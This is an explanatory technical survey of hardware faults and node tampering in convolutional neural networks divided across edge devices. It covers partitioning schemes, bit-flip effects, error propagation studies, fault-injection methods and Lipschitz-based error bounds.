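# Faults and Tampering in CNN Inference Split Across Edge Devices

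## How a CNN is divided among devices and how its numbers can be corrupted

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model, used mainly on images, that passes pixel values through a series of layers to produce an answer, such as the name of the object in the picture. Inference means running a trained network on new data. Large CNNs need more memory and energy than a small camera, sensor or drone can supply, so engineers sometimes divide one network among several such edge devices. Each device, or node, computes part of the network and sends its result to the next. If a node makes a hardware error or someone tampers with it, the next node computes from wrong numbers and normally has nothing to check them against.

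Chip reliability engineers study the accidental errors, and security researchers study the tampering. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, observe that the two groups have worked on divided networks largely in isolation, although in both cases the damage shows up in the array of numbers that one device sends to another.

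### What the layers compute

A layer takes in an array of numbers and outputs another, called the feature map, whose values are also called activations. Each array has a height, a width and a number of channels; a colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. *The Effects of Partitioning Strategies on Energy Consumption in Distributed CNN Inference* (Tang and Stefanov, 2022) describes a layer as an operation on a small window that moves across the input in fixed steps.

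In a convolutional layer the window carries weights, numbers that training has set. At each stop the device multiplies every input value under the window by its weight and adds up the products, plus a constant (the bias):

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A filter is a set of weights that produces one output channel, using the same weights at every position in the input. An activation function usually follows, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Pooling has no weights and shrinks the feature map by replacing each small patch with its largest value or its average. Normalisation shifts and rescales values to keep them in a steady range. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last such layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's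 answer.

LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Kundu, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Special Session*, count 416,520 multiplications for one image in LeNet-5, 405,600 of them in the convolutional layers, and about 15.5 billion in the large image classifier VGG-16. In most CNNs the convolutional layers need the most computation and the fully connected layers the most memory, and engineers divide the network among devices accordingly.

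### Whole layers in sequence, or pieces of a layer in parallel

Layer-wise partitioning gives each node one or more whole layers, which the nodes compute in sequence. The alternative is to split each layer so that several devices work on it at once. In *Where to Split?*, Masud, Foley and colleagues (2026) explain that edge systems tend to keep layers whole because splitting a layer requires heavy traffic over fast links, which most edge networks lack. With whole layers, each device only sends its output to the next one. The researchers divided six CNNs between two Raspberry Pi 4B boards, which are cheap single-board computers, and tried every valid cut. The best cut was often far from the middle. MobileNetV2, a compact network of 21 blocks of layers, ran fastest (7.8 images per second) with three blocks on the first board and eighteen on the second, because the early blocks need the most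 computing. Choosing the cut for speed therefore determines how much of the network each node holds, and so how much of it a bad node can damage directly.

A single layer can be divided among devices in several ways. Each device can process one tile of the input feature map. Convolution windows at the edge of a tile extend into the neighbouring tile, so the devices repeat some calculations. In the schemes that *PICO* (2022) uses, every device also needs a full copy of the network. Alternatively, each device can hold some of the filters of every layer and compute some of the output channels, which the devices must then combine. *Pervasive AI for IoT applications* (2021) describes the same idea for fully connected layers, where each device receives all the inputs and computes a few of the outputs. No division is fastest in every case. In the tests in *FlexPie* (2025), dividing the fifth layer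 of MobileNet into a two-dimensional grid was the fastest option on four devices and the slowest on three.

A node that holds one tile or a few filters can corrupt only that piece of the feature map, at least until the next layer mixes the pieces. In a layer-wise chain, any node can corrupt everything the network has extracted from the image, because all of it passes through every node.

Papers use conflicting names for these schemes, so the same word can refer to different ways of dividing a network. Mehrafrooz, Siyadatzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CNN Partitioning Strategies for Distributed Inference*, call the layer-wise scheme vertical. *DistrEdge* (2022) uses "horizontally" for cuts between groups of layers and "vertically" for cuts inside them. Tang and Stefanov use "vertical" only for a scheme in which one device holds non-consecutive layers. Asif, Kazmi and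 colleagues (2025), in *SHEATH*, use "horizontal collaboration" to mean edge devices sharing work without a central server, and they divide the network into whole layers.

Split computing partitions a CNN layer-wise into two parts, a head on a small device and a tail on a server. Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia (2021), in *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications*, write it as z = M_H(x) and y = M_T(z), where x is the image, z the feature map at the cut and y the answer. In early systems the head and tail kept the original weights, so the split did not change the result. However, z usually becomes smaller than x only in the later layers, so a cut that reduces the data sent leaves most of the work to the small device. Newer systems therefore add a bottleneck to the network, which compresses z before the device transmits it.

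### One image through five nodes

The table follows one 28 × 28 greyscale image of a digit (784 numbers) through LeNet-5 on five nodes, with a ReLU after each convolution.

| Node | Computes | Weights and biases held | Sends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first convolution, pooling | 156 | 14 × 14 × 6 = 1,176 values |
| 2 | second convolution | 2,416 | 10 × 10 × 16 = 1,600 values |
| 3 | pooling | none | 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 values |
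| 4 | third convolution | 48,120 | 120 values |
| 5 | two fully connected layers | 11,014 | 10 scores, one per digit |

Asif and colleagues give a pooling layer its own node in their test chain. The data sent between nodes becomes smaller than the original image only after node 3.

Node 4 receives 400 numbers, holds its own 48,120 parameters and sends 120 numbers. It does not hold the image, the other nodes' weights or the final scores. Whoever controls node 4 can change its weights, its intermediate values and its output. *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?* (Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan, 2020) assumes an attacker in this position, with the first and last nodes trusted and the ones between them untrusted. Asif and colleagues call a node trusted if it computes its part correctly, even if its owner may be curious about the data. An untrusted node is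 one that nobody has verified, and it may still compute its part correctly.

Asif and colleagues also assume secure links, so that data can change only on a node. Securing links adds a lot of processing time on small hardware. When Mehrafrooz and colleagues protected the links with ASCON, a lightweight method of encrypting and authenticating data, one device's processing time rose from 0.122 to 4.432 seconds. Many systems leave the links unprotected for this reason. Authentication also protects data only in transit between nodes, since whoever controls a node can authenticate false output.

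### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three standard terms in reliability engineering. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can be dormant. For example, a memory cell stuck at 0 causes no error while the bit stored there is supposed to be 0.

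They also explain that when component A fails, its failure is an external fault for component B, which depends on it. Suppose a disturbance flips a bit in node 2's memory. The disturbance is the fault, and the wrong value is the error. If node 2 sends a feature map corrupted by that value, node 2 has failed, and node 3 receives an external fault even though its own hardware is sound. The whole chain fails only if the final answer is wrong.

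A corrupted value often does not change the network's output. Pooling may discard it, or a ReLU may set it to zero when the correct result was also zero. Neural network researchers call this masking, though Avižienis and colleagues use the word for the systematic use of redundancy to hide errors. An error that is not masked can spread. In *Understanding error propagation in deep learning neural network (DNN) accelerators and applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the number format, the values themselves, how often the hardware reuses data, and the types of layers. Engineers call a wrong result that arrives without an error signal silent data corruption.

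### Accidents, wear and intent

A transient fault corrupts a value once and leaves no lasting damage. Kundu and colleagues list cosmic radiation and brief drops in supply voltage among the causes. A permanent fault stays in the hardware, typically as a bit stuck at 0 or 1. According to *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021), a reset or reboot generally clears a transient fault, while the usual remedy for a permanent one is to replace the chip. Ageing components also produce intermittent faults, which come and go. Permanent faults tend to do more harm than transient ones. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study of a six-layer fully connected network in which they caused more errors.

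Experiments on transient faults often assume at most one fault per inference. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) does so because such faults are rare relative to the time an inference takes. This assumption is reasonable for accidental faults but not for attacks, in which a person chooses which values to change and how many. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) also distinguishes random hardware faults from bit flips that an attacker aims at particular weights.

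The effect of a wrong value depends as much on where it sits as on what caused it. In the five-node chain, each filter in node 4 covers the entire input, so one wrong activation among the 400 that node 4 receives enters all 120 of its outputs, but only for that image. One wrong weight in node 4 enters only one of the 120 outputs, but it does so for every image until someone reloads the weights. Node 2 applies each filter at 100 positions, so one wrong weight there enters 100 output values. Kundu and colleagues give this reuse of weights as the reason radiation-induced bit flips can reduce accuracy even at sea level.

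A one-time disturbance can thus have a lasting effect if it corrupts a stored weight. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) injects transient faults into both activations and weights but removes each one after a single image, so its results for transient faults leave out the harm that an uncorrected weight would cause on later images.

Link noise and altered input images can also make a feature map look as if a node had corrupted it. Noise may distort the values in transit, and *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) reports that noisy but untampered feature maps can overlap substantially with manipulated ones. Esposito and colleagues consider an attacker who alters the input image while the hardware works correctly. The right response depends on the cause, since a hardware fault calls for a self-test or repair, while an altered image should be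 rejected.

### Nodes that stop and nodes that send false values

A node whose battery dies sends nothing. The next node can detect this with a timeout, but the chain delivers no answer until a replacement takes over. Avižienis and colleagues call this a halt, or a silent failure if there is no output at all. The second term is easy to confuse with silent data corruption, in which output arrives but is wrong.

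A tampered node sends a feature map of the right size, on time and with plausible numbers, so a timeout does not detect the tampering. In the same vocabulary, this is an unsignaled content failure. If the node also sends different versions to different receivers, such as a correct copy to a checker and a false one to its successor, the failure is inconsistent, or Byzantine. In a plain chain each node has only one receiver, so a Byzantine failure can occur only if a second receiver is added.

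### Which bit flips

A single flipped bit may change a number slightly or by a factor of forty. Small devices often store numbers in fixed point, with a set number of binary digits after the point. One such format has 16 bits, eight of them fractional, and uses two's complement, the usual way of representing negative numbers. Bit 0, at the right, is worth 1/256. The value doubles with each bit to the left, up to 64 for bit 14, and bit 15 is worth −128. The number 1.5 has a 1 in bits 8 and 7 (1 + ½) and zeros elsewhere.

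| Bit flipped | Stored pattern | Value | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00000001 10000000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 00000001 10000001 | 1.50390625 | 1.50390625 |
| 14 | 01000001 10000000 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| 15 | 10000001 10000000 | −126.5 | 0 |

In activations, flipping a lower bit can do more damage than flipping the top bit. Flipping bit 15 causes the largest change, 128, but if this happens just before a ReLU, the ReLU outputs zero and the remaining error is 1.5. Flipping bit 14 gives 65.5, which passes through the ReLU unchanged and would also be the maximum in any max-pooling patch whose other values are of ordinary size.

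Weights do not pass through a ReLU before use, so a weight that a bit flip makes negative is not set to zero. If the corrupted 1.5 is a weight and its input is 2, the product becomes −253 instead of 3. Kundu and colleagues tested bit flips in the 8-bit weights of a small fully connected network and found that flips in the sign bit did the most harm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 250 sign-bit flips per layer reduced accuracy by 1–2%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, 40 per layer were enough to cause that loss.

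### What "accuracy" counts

Accuracy normally means the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Asif and colleagues use this measure when they report 98.87% for their undisturbed network on MNIST. Mehrafrooz and colleagues instead count how often a reconstructed image's class matches the one the network gave the original, whether or not that class was right.

Mohammed and colleagues report a score of 100% for AlexNet, an older image classifier, after some of their alterations to its weights. AlexNet correctly labels only about 60% of the images in ImageNet, its standard test set, so the score makes sense only as agreement with the unaltered network. Agreement can differ widely from accuracy, which is measured against the true labels. If a network is right on 90% of images and a fault changes its answer on 5%, agreement is 95%, but accuracy can be anywhere from 85%, if every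 changed answer had been right, to 95%, if the fault corrected a wrong answer every time.

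## Accidental bit errors and how they travel through the layers

In 2017, Li and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in four simulated image classifiers and counted how often the classification changed. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) restated the findings and compared them with results from newer networks.

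ConvNet, the smallest of the four networks, has three convolutional and two fully connected layers and classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set into ten classes. AlexNet and CaffeNet (five convolutional and three fully connected layers each) and NiN (twelve convolutional layers) classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. All four use ReLU and max pooling. The group ran them in six number formats: 64-, 32- and 16-bit floating point, and three fixed-point formats.

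Neural network accelerators are chips that contain hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic units. Li and colleagues injected faults into latches, which hold a value while an arithmetic unit works on it, and buffers, the on-chip memories that supply the same value repeatedly. They injected 3,000 random faults into each latch and each buffer, one per run. They left out control logic, main memory and the connections between chips. Without access to the chips' designs, they modified a software simulator and matched each line of its code to a piece of hardware.

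A run counted as silent data corruption if its top-ranked class differed from that of the fault-free run, so the rates below measure disagreement with the fault-free network rather than lost accuracy.

### Which flips change the answer

The number format mattered more than the network. In AlexNet, 7.19% of faults changed the answer in a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 bits for the whole-number part, against 0.38% in 32-bit floating point. With only five whole-number bits, the fixed-point rate fell by a factor of 240, to about 0.03%. (Li and colleagues give the factor as 260 in 2025.)

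A bit flip changes the network's answer more often in some number formats than in others because the format limits the size of the error. Bit 30 is worth 1,048,576 in a format with 21 whole-number bits, but it is worth only 16 in a format with five. In CaffeNet, flipping that bit changed the answer in 26.65% of runs in the first format and 0.22% in the second. Flips in the fractional bits never changed the answer in either format.

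A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 bits for its digits. In NiN, only flips in the high-order exponent bits tended to change the answer, and flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. The top exponent bit, bit 30, is 0 in every number smaller than 2 and 1 in every larger one, so the same flip has very different effects:

| Correct value | Bit 30 before the flip | Value after the flip |
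|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1.5 | 0 | not a number |
| 3 | 1 | practically 0 |

Most values in a network are close to zero, where a flip from 0 to 1 does the most damage. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point value only turns 0.5 into −0.5. But in the 8-bit weights that Kundu and colleagues tested, the sign bit carries the largest value, and flipping it did the most harm.

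Li and colleagues also compared wrong activations with the range of values each layer normally produces. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, 80% of the wrong values that changed the answer lay outside that range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones. They used this difference to build an error detector. The detector would not help ConvNet, because its normal values stay between about −9 and 12 and a small error can change its answer.

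### How one wrong activation spreads

The receptive field of an output is the patch of input values it depends on. A wrong input value can therefore affect only the outputs whose receptive fields contain it. Suppose a bit flip on node 1 of the five-node LeNet-5 chain raises one value near the middle of the 14 × 14 × 6 feature map by δ.

Node 2 moves a 5 × 5 window over this feature map, and the wrong value falls under the window at 25 positions. Each of the 16 filters visits all 25, so the error enters 400 sums. In each sum a different weight w multiplies the wrong value, and the result becomes

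y′ = y + wδ

A weight close to zero almost removes the error, while a weight larger than 1 enlarges it. Node 3 pools 2 × 2 patches, and the damaged 5 × 5 square touches nine of them in each of the 16 channels. Node 4 then mixes the damaged values into all 120 of its outputs.

| Node | Output values the error can reach | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1,176 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 400 of 1,600 | 25% |
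| 3 | 144 of 400 | 36% |
| 4 | 120 of 120 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

A wrong value in the corner of node 1's output falls under only one window position and reaches 16 values on node 2. Smaller filters also spread errors more slowly. With 3 × 3 filters moving one step at a time, an error reaches a 3 × 3 square in every channel after one layer, a 5 × 5 square after two, and a square of side 2k + 1 after k.

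*Approximation and Fault Resiliency of DNN Accelerators* (Ahmadilivani, Barbareschi and colleagues, 2023) measured how bit errors spread through a small 8-bit network that tells people from animals. They flipped 10% of the bits in the first convolution's feature map. After pooling, 9.07% of the bits were wrong. The second convolution raised the share to 16.76%, and the second pooling layer lowered it only to 16.51%. The network's accuracy, 93.34% without faults, dropped by 16.73%.

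### What removes an error

Theory can bound the worst-case growth of the error δ, but in practice ReLU, pooling and some forms of normalisation often shrink or remove δ.

As with the corrupted 1.5 earlier, ReLU limits errors that push a value below zero and passes large positive ones unchanged. A large positive δ therefore pushes outputs with a positive weight far too high, but at worst sets those with a negative weight to zero.

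Max pooling also often hides errors that lower a value but passes on large increases. In a patch with the values 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a flip that turns 0.4 into 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.9, so the error disappears. If the flip turns 0.4 into 65, the patch outputs 65 and discards the three correct values. Average pooling over the same patch would divide either error by four but not remove it.

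AlexNet and CaffeNet have a further safeguard after their first two convolutions, called local response normalisation. It divides each activation a by a term that grows with the squares of the activations at the same position in neighbouring channels:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × Σa²)^0.75

Suppose a flip produces the value 65,000 among activations close to zero. The divisor becomes about 16,600 and the output about 3.9, which is smaller than many correct values. The layer also divides correct activations in the neighbouring channels by the same 16,600, which reduces them almost to zero. This damage covers one position in a few channels and disturbs the later layers much less than an activation of 65,000 would.

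Li and colleagues found that faults in the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet rarely changed the answer, and that the distance between faulty and correct feature maps dropped sharply after the first normalisation layer. ConvNet and NiN have no normalisation layers, and faults changed their answers at roughly the same rate across the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers of AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet were the most sensitive, since every output depends on every input and few layers remain to remove the error.

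How far an error spreads is a poor predictor of whether it changes the network's answer. One very large value is more likely to change the answer than many slightly wrong ones. Li and colleagues compared AlexNet's last layer bit by bit with a fault-free run and found that 19.38% of the bits differed after faults in the first layer and 1.63% after faults in the fifth. On average, ReLU or pooling stopped 84.36% of faults before the last layer, and only 5.5% of those that got through changed the top class.

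Errors in stored weights also tend to either vanish early or persist to the output. Ahmadilivani and colleagues flipped single bits in the 32-bit floating-point weights of three networks and called a fault masked if it left the final scores unchanged. In LeNet-5, no masked fault altered any feature map after the faulty layer's. In ResNet20, 87.99% of masked faults had no effect on the next layer's feature map, compared with 99.17% in the much larger DenseNet121. Faults that changed the answer usually distorted the faulty layer's own feature map strongly. In a divided network, the worst errors are therefore often already visible in the data that the faulty node sends.

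### Faults in memory that the chip reads repeatedly

A wrong value in a latch is used in one calculation, while a wrong value in a buffer can be used in hundreds before the chip overwrites it. Li and colleagues measured the difference on a model of Eyeriss, an accelerator with a large shared buffer and small private memories beside each arithmetic unit, with all numbers in 16-bit fixed point.

| Network | Shared buffer | Weight memory | Input register | Partial-sum register |
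|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 69.70% | 66.37% | 70.90% | 27.98% |
| AlexNet | 0.16% | 3.17% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 2.87% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| NiN | 0.03% | 4.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

*Share of faults that changed the answer.*

In the three large networks, errors in weight memory did the most harm because the chip uses each weight at many positions. An error in an input register affects only one row of a feature map, and one in a partial-sum register affects only the next addition.

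These percentages assume that a fault has occurred. To estimate the failure rate, the group multiplied each one by the memory's size and by the natural rate of bit flips, about 20.5 per megabit in a billion hours. The shared buffer holds 6.1 megabits, so it has about 125 flips in a billion hours. With AlexNet, 0.16% of them change the answer, which gives 0.2 failures. With ConvNet, there are 87 failures. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 allows ten for the entire chip.

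ConvNet's result is a concern for small devices because they often run small networks, and a shallow network has few layers in which an error can disappear.

### Why one random flip in software can misstate the damage

Many experimenters simulate faults by running the network in ordinary software and flipping one bit in a randomly chosen activation or weight. This takes few resources and can be done before the chip is built, but real faults differ in how many values they corrupt and where they occur.

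Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, studied the number of corrupted values with a framework called CLASSES. They took the operations of YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images, and ran each one separately on a graphics processor (GPU) while flipping single bits in its registers. Of 360,000 injections, 137,004 corrupted the output. Simple operations such as addition usually produced one wrong value, while convolutions often produced several, in recognisable patterns:

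| Operation | One value | Part of a row in one channel | Same position in several channels | Row and channels together | No regular pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 1 × 1 filters | 42.7% | 18.7% | 20.6% | 16.2% | 1.8% |
| Convolution, 3 × 3 filters | 40.9% | 13.1% | 32.9% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Batch normalisation | 77.8% | 2.5% | 12.7% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Addition | 90.3% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% |

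The group called the pattern in the fourth column "bullet wake" and the one in the fifth "shattered glass". Both arise because a GPU computes a convolution with many cooperating threads that share memory, so one thread's wrong result reaches others. A bullet wake affects the next layer more than a single wrong value does, because each filter in that layer sums over all the channels and may include hundreds of wrong values at once.

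CLASSES reproduces these patterns in software. For YOLOv3, its results matched those of direct injection on the GPU in 98.72% of cases on whether the network still detected the same objects. However, the injection tool used in that comparison flips one register bit at a time.

A particle beam strikes the whole chip, so it does not have this limitation. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed two NVIDIA GPUs to neutrons for the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation. YOLOv3 missed or misjudged objects 8.66 times as often as single-bit injection in software predicted. Software injection came close to the measured rate when it corrupted the results of a whole group of 32 threads. The researchers injected faults only on images that had already led to serious errors in the beam,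 so the match may be less close on ordinary images. Beam tests also show the final result but little of the error's path through the chip, as *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out.

Edge devices often use a systolic array instead of a GPU. In this grid of arithmetic units, each unit passes values to its neighbours, so a flip in one register can corrupt several outputs. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulates the circuit only for the small piece of a layer that the fault hits and runs everything else in ordinary software. This took 6% longer than software-only injection and was on average 569 times faster than simulating the whole chip. The method makes large experiments with realistic faults practical, at least for this type of chip.

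Software injection also tends to assume that every weight and activation is equally likely to suffer a fault. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, replaced the plain average over all faults with an expected value:

expected accuracy = Σ p(j) × A(j)

Here A(j) is the accuracy after a fault in item j, and p(j) is the probability that a fault hits that item. The calculation of p(j) uses the time the chip spends on the layer, the share of storage cells that hold this kind of value, and the number of values stored in those cells in turn. The calculated probabilities closely matched the results of 2.6 billion circuit-level simulations.

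In LeNet-5, the third convolution, on node 4, holds 78% of the network's weights and biases but performs only 11.5% of the multiplications. The second convolution, on node 2, holds 4% of the weights and biases and performs 58% of the multiplications. Picking a stored weight uniformly at random would usually select one on node 4, but if the nodes are identical, a fault in the arithmetic units would hit node 2 five times as often as node 4. If the weight memory has no error correction, node 4 is more exposed to memory faults, because their risk grows with the number of stored bits.

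Using these probabilities and including faults in the control circuits, Tyagi and colleagues estimated that AlexNet loses an average of 11.4% of its accuracy per fault, compared with 0.7% under uniform software injection. Most of the gap comes from the control circuits, where a flip usually crashes the accelerator, and they count a crash as zero accuracy. Without those circuits, their estimate was slightly below that of the software method, which wrongly assumes that a faulty weight corrupts every output it could reach. Random software flips may therefore overstate the damage from silent errors alone.

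### Choosing which faults to inject

Testing every possible fault is rarely feasible. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) counts 9.4 million possible activation faults per image in ResNet8, one of the smallest networks in use, and 232 million in a large image-recognition transformer. Researchers therefore test a random sample and estimate the failure rate from it. By the usual formula, about 16,600 random faults are enough to estimate an unknown failure rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. A full study needs such an estimate for each layer and each bit position, so the total soon reaches hundreds of thousands of faults.

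Current experiments inject faults in different ways. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026), which concerns spacecraft, injects one fault per inference, as many such experiments do, into a random bit chosen from everything an 8-bit network stores or computes. It ignores particles that flip several bits at once. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) instead gives each number in a layer a fixed chance of corruption, so one run can contain many faults. The two papers' failure rates are not comparable because the first describes a rare accident and the second a device with a high error rate.

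TreeFI keeps the single flip and changes how the sample is drawn. As the table for bit 30 shows, the effect of a flip depends on the value already stored. Bires and colleagues use this in four steps:

1. They run the network without faults and record how often each value occurs in each layer.
2. For each layer and bit position, a regression tree (a simple algorithm that splits a range at the points where an outcome changes) divides the values into intervals in which the flip has a similar effect on the number itself.
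3. They assign more injections to intervals that are common and whose outcome is uncertain. If a flip in some interval is almost always harmless or almost always harmful, a few trials are enough. In symbols, the number of injections is proportional to W√(r(1 − r)), where W is the interval's frequency and r a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. They weight each interval's measured failure rate by W and add up the results.

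On ResNet8, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections in activations and took 28 minutes, while an established sampling method that does not group faults by stored value needed 740,354 and took over seven hours. ResNet8 is small enough to test every fault and find the true rates, and TreeFI's estimates were closer to them than the older method's. The reduction in injections was smaller for weights (79,426 against 753,050) because weights vary less than activations.

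Bires and colleagues aim for an error of at most one percentage point. The errors in their tests were far smaller, but the target is loose for networks in which fewer than 1% of faults change the answer. They also state that they did not try to make the faults realistic. TreeFI estimates the effects of single random bit flips more efficiently, so it has the same weaknesses as that fault model.

### Which of the 2017 findings hold for newer networks

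Most single bit flips are harmless. The 2025 article by Li and colleagues collects failure rates from studies that corrupted one activation in 8-bit ImageNet networks: 0.8% for AlexNet, 0.7% for ShuffleNet, 0.3% for GoogLeNet, 0.25% for ResNet50 and 0.15% for VGG-19. These studies injected faults in software, so the rates could be too low for chips where one fault corrupts many values.

Bires and colleagues exhaustively tested ResNet8 in 32-bit floating point and also found a high-order bit, bit 30, to be the most vulnerable. An 8-bit integer has no bit that can cause such a large error, because one flip changes its value by at most half its range. 8-bit chips add up products in 32-bit registers, where a flip can cause a much larger error, but they normally clip the total to the 8-bit range before passing it on.

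The 2017 finding that faults in later layers are more likely to change the answer does not hold for every network. Li and colleagues repeat it in 2025, but in ResNet8 the first three layers had the highest failure rates. The 2017 pattern appeared in AlexNet and CaffeNet, whose early layers had local response normalisation, but not in NiN. ResNets and most other recent CNNs use batch normalisation instead. During inference, batch normalisation shifts and scales each channel by constants fixed in training, so it does not shrink an outlier relative to its neighbours. Putting the most fragile layers on the most reliable node therefore requires measuring which layers are most fragile in that network.

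## What theory says about error growth from layer to layer

A mathematical bound covers every fault up to a given size, including deliberate faults that random fault injection would almost never hit. But most bounds are far larger than the errors that reach the output in practice.

### The worst-case bound

A network with L layers applies one function after another. If h₁ is the first layer, h₂ the second and so on, the whole network is

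f(x) = h_L(… h₂(h₁(x)) …)

The size of an error, written ‖u − v‖, is the square root of the summed squares of all differences between a correct feature map u and a corrupted one v. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K for which

‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖

for every pair of inputs. K is therefore the most by which the layer can stretch a difference.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects the Lipschitz constants of common layers. ReLU has a constant of 1. The sigmoid, an activation function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has a constant of ¼. For a convolutional or fully connected layer, the constant K is the largest singular value of the weights, which is the most they can stretch any input. ResNets add the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block's constant is at most 1 + K, where K is the constant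 of the layers inside the block. This bound is never below 1, and for ten blocks with K = 0.5 it reaches 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

Suppose a node adds an error of size e to the output of layer l. The next layer can enlarge it to at most K_{l+1}e, and the one after that to at most K_{l+2}K_{l+1}e. At the network's output, the error is at most e times the product of the constants of all layers after l. Layer l's own constant does not matter, because the error is added after that layer's computation.

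If several layers are faulty, let e_l be the difference between what layer l's node sends and what a sound node would have sent from the same input. The total error E_l after layer l is then at most the old error, stretched by K_l, plus the new one:

E_l ≤ K_l E_{l−1} + e_l

Applying this from the first layer to the last gives

E_L ≤ e₁K₂K₃…K_L + e₂K₃…K_L + … + e_L

If three layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 2 and an error of 0.1 is added after each, the total error is at most 0.1 after the first layer, 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 after the second and 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7 after the third. The three errors contribute at most 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to that final total. If each constant were ½, they would contribute at most 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, and the last layer's error would matter most.

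A layer that computes correctly adds no error term of its own, but it still scales the errors it receives. *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to networks in which some layers are fixed, known operations, so only the learned layers add an error term.

The errors can simply be added up only if each e_l is known, and e_l can depend on earlier faults. A weight that is wrong by 0.5 adds an error of 0.75 when its input is 1.5, but 32.75 when an earlier bit flip has changed that input to 65.5. Injecting faults into one node at a time can therefore underestimate their combined effect.

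### Neurons that crash or send arbitrary values

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, applied this kind of bound to individual neurons, the units that each compute one activation. They treat every neuron as a separate device that can fail on its own, as on some brain-inspired chips, and rule out any retraining after a failure. Their assumptions are:

- Every neuron feeds all neurons in the next layer, and the network outputs a single number.
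- The activation function rises from 0 to 1 and has a Lipschitz constant K, like the sigmoid.
- The network approximates the desired function to within ε′, while its users accept an error of up to ε. The gap ε − ε′ is the room for faults.
- A crashed neuron counts as sending 0. A Byzantine neuron can send any value up to a limit C, which is the most that a connection can carry.

In a network with one layer of neurons, each crash removes at most w from the output, where w is the largest weight leading to the output. If users accept an error of ε and the network achieves ε′, it therefore tolerates up to (ε − ε′)/w crashes. For example, if ε is 0.10, ε′ is 0.04 and w is 0.01, any six neurons can crash.

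For Byzantine neurons in L layers, the error at the output is at most

Fep = C × Σ f_l K^(L−l) w_out ∏ (N_m − f_m) w_m

Here f_l of the N_l neurons in layer l are faulty, w_m is the largest weight leading into layer m, and w_out is the largest weight leading to the output. The sum runs over all layers l, and the product over the layers m after l. The network tolerates the faults if Fep (forward error propagation) is at most ε − ε′.

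In a network with two layers of ten neurons, K = ¼, C = 1 and no weight above 0.1, one Byzantine neuron in the second layer shifts the output by at most 0.1. One in the first layer shifts the input of each second-layer neuron by at most 0.1, which the sigmoid reduces to at most 0.025. The errors from the ten second-layer neurons, each multiplied by a weight of at most 0.1, add up to at most 0.025 at the output. If one neuron in each layer is faulty, the bound is 0.1 + 0.0225 = 0.1225, because only the nine working neurons in the second layer pass on the first-layer error.

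Without the limit C, a single Byzantine neuron in the last layer can push the output arbitrarily far, and El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network tolerates this. C must also be read as a limit on the error, not only on the value sent, because a neuron that should send 1 but sends −C has an error of C + 1, which the proof does not account for.

The result carries over only partly to a CNN divided among devices. ReLU has no upper limit, so the number format must set C. In the 16-bit format with eight fractional bits, C would be about 128, too large for a useful guarantee. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that convolutional layers tolerate more failures than their general formula allows, since each neuron takes input from only a small patch and the layer reuses its weights. However, their tolerance theorem requires at least one sound neuron in every layer. In layer-wise partitioning, a tampered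 node can violate this condition because it controls all the neurons in its layers.

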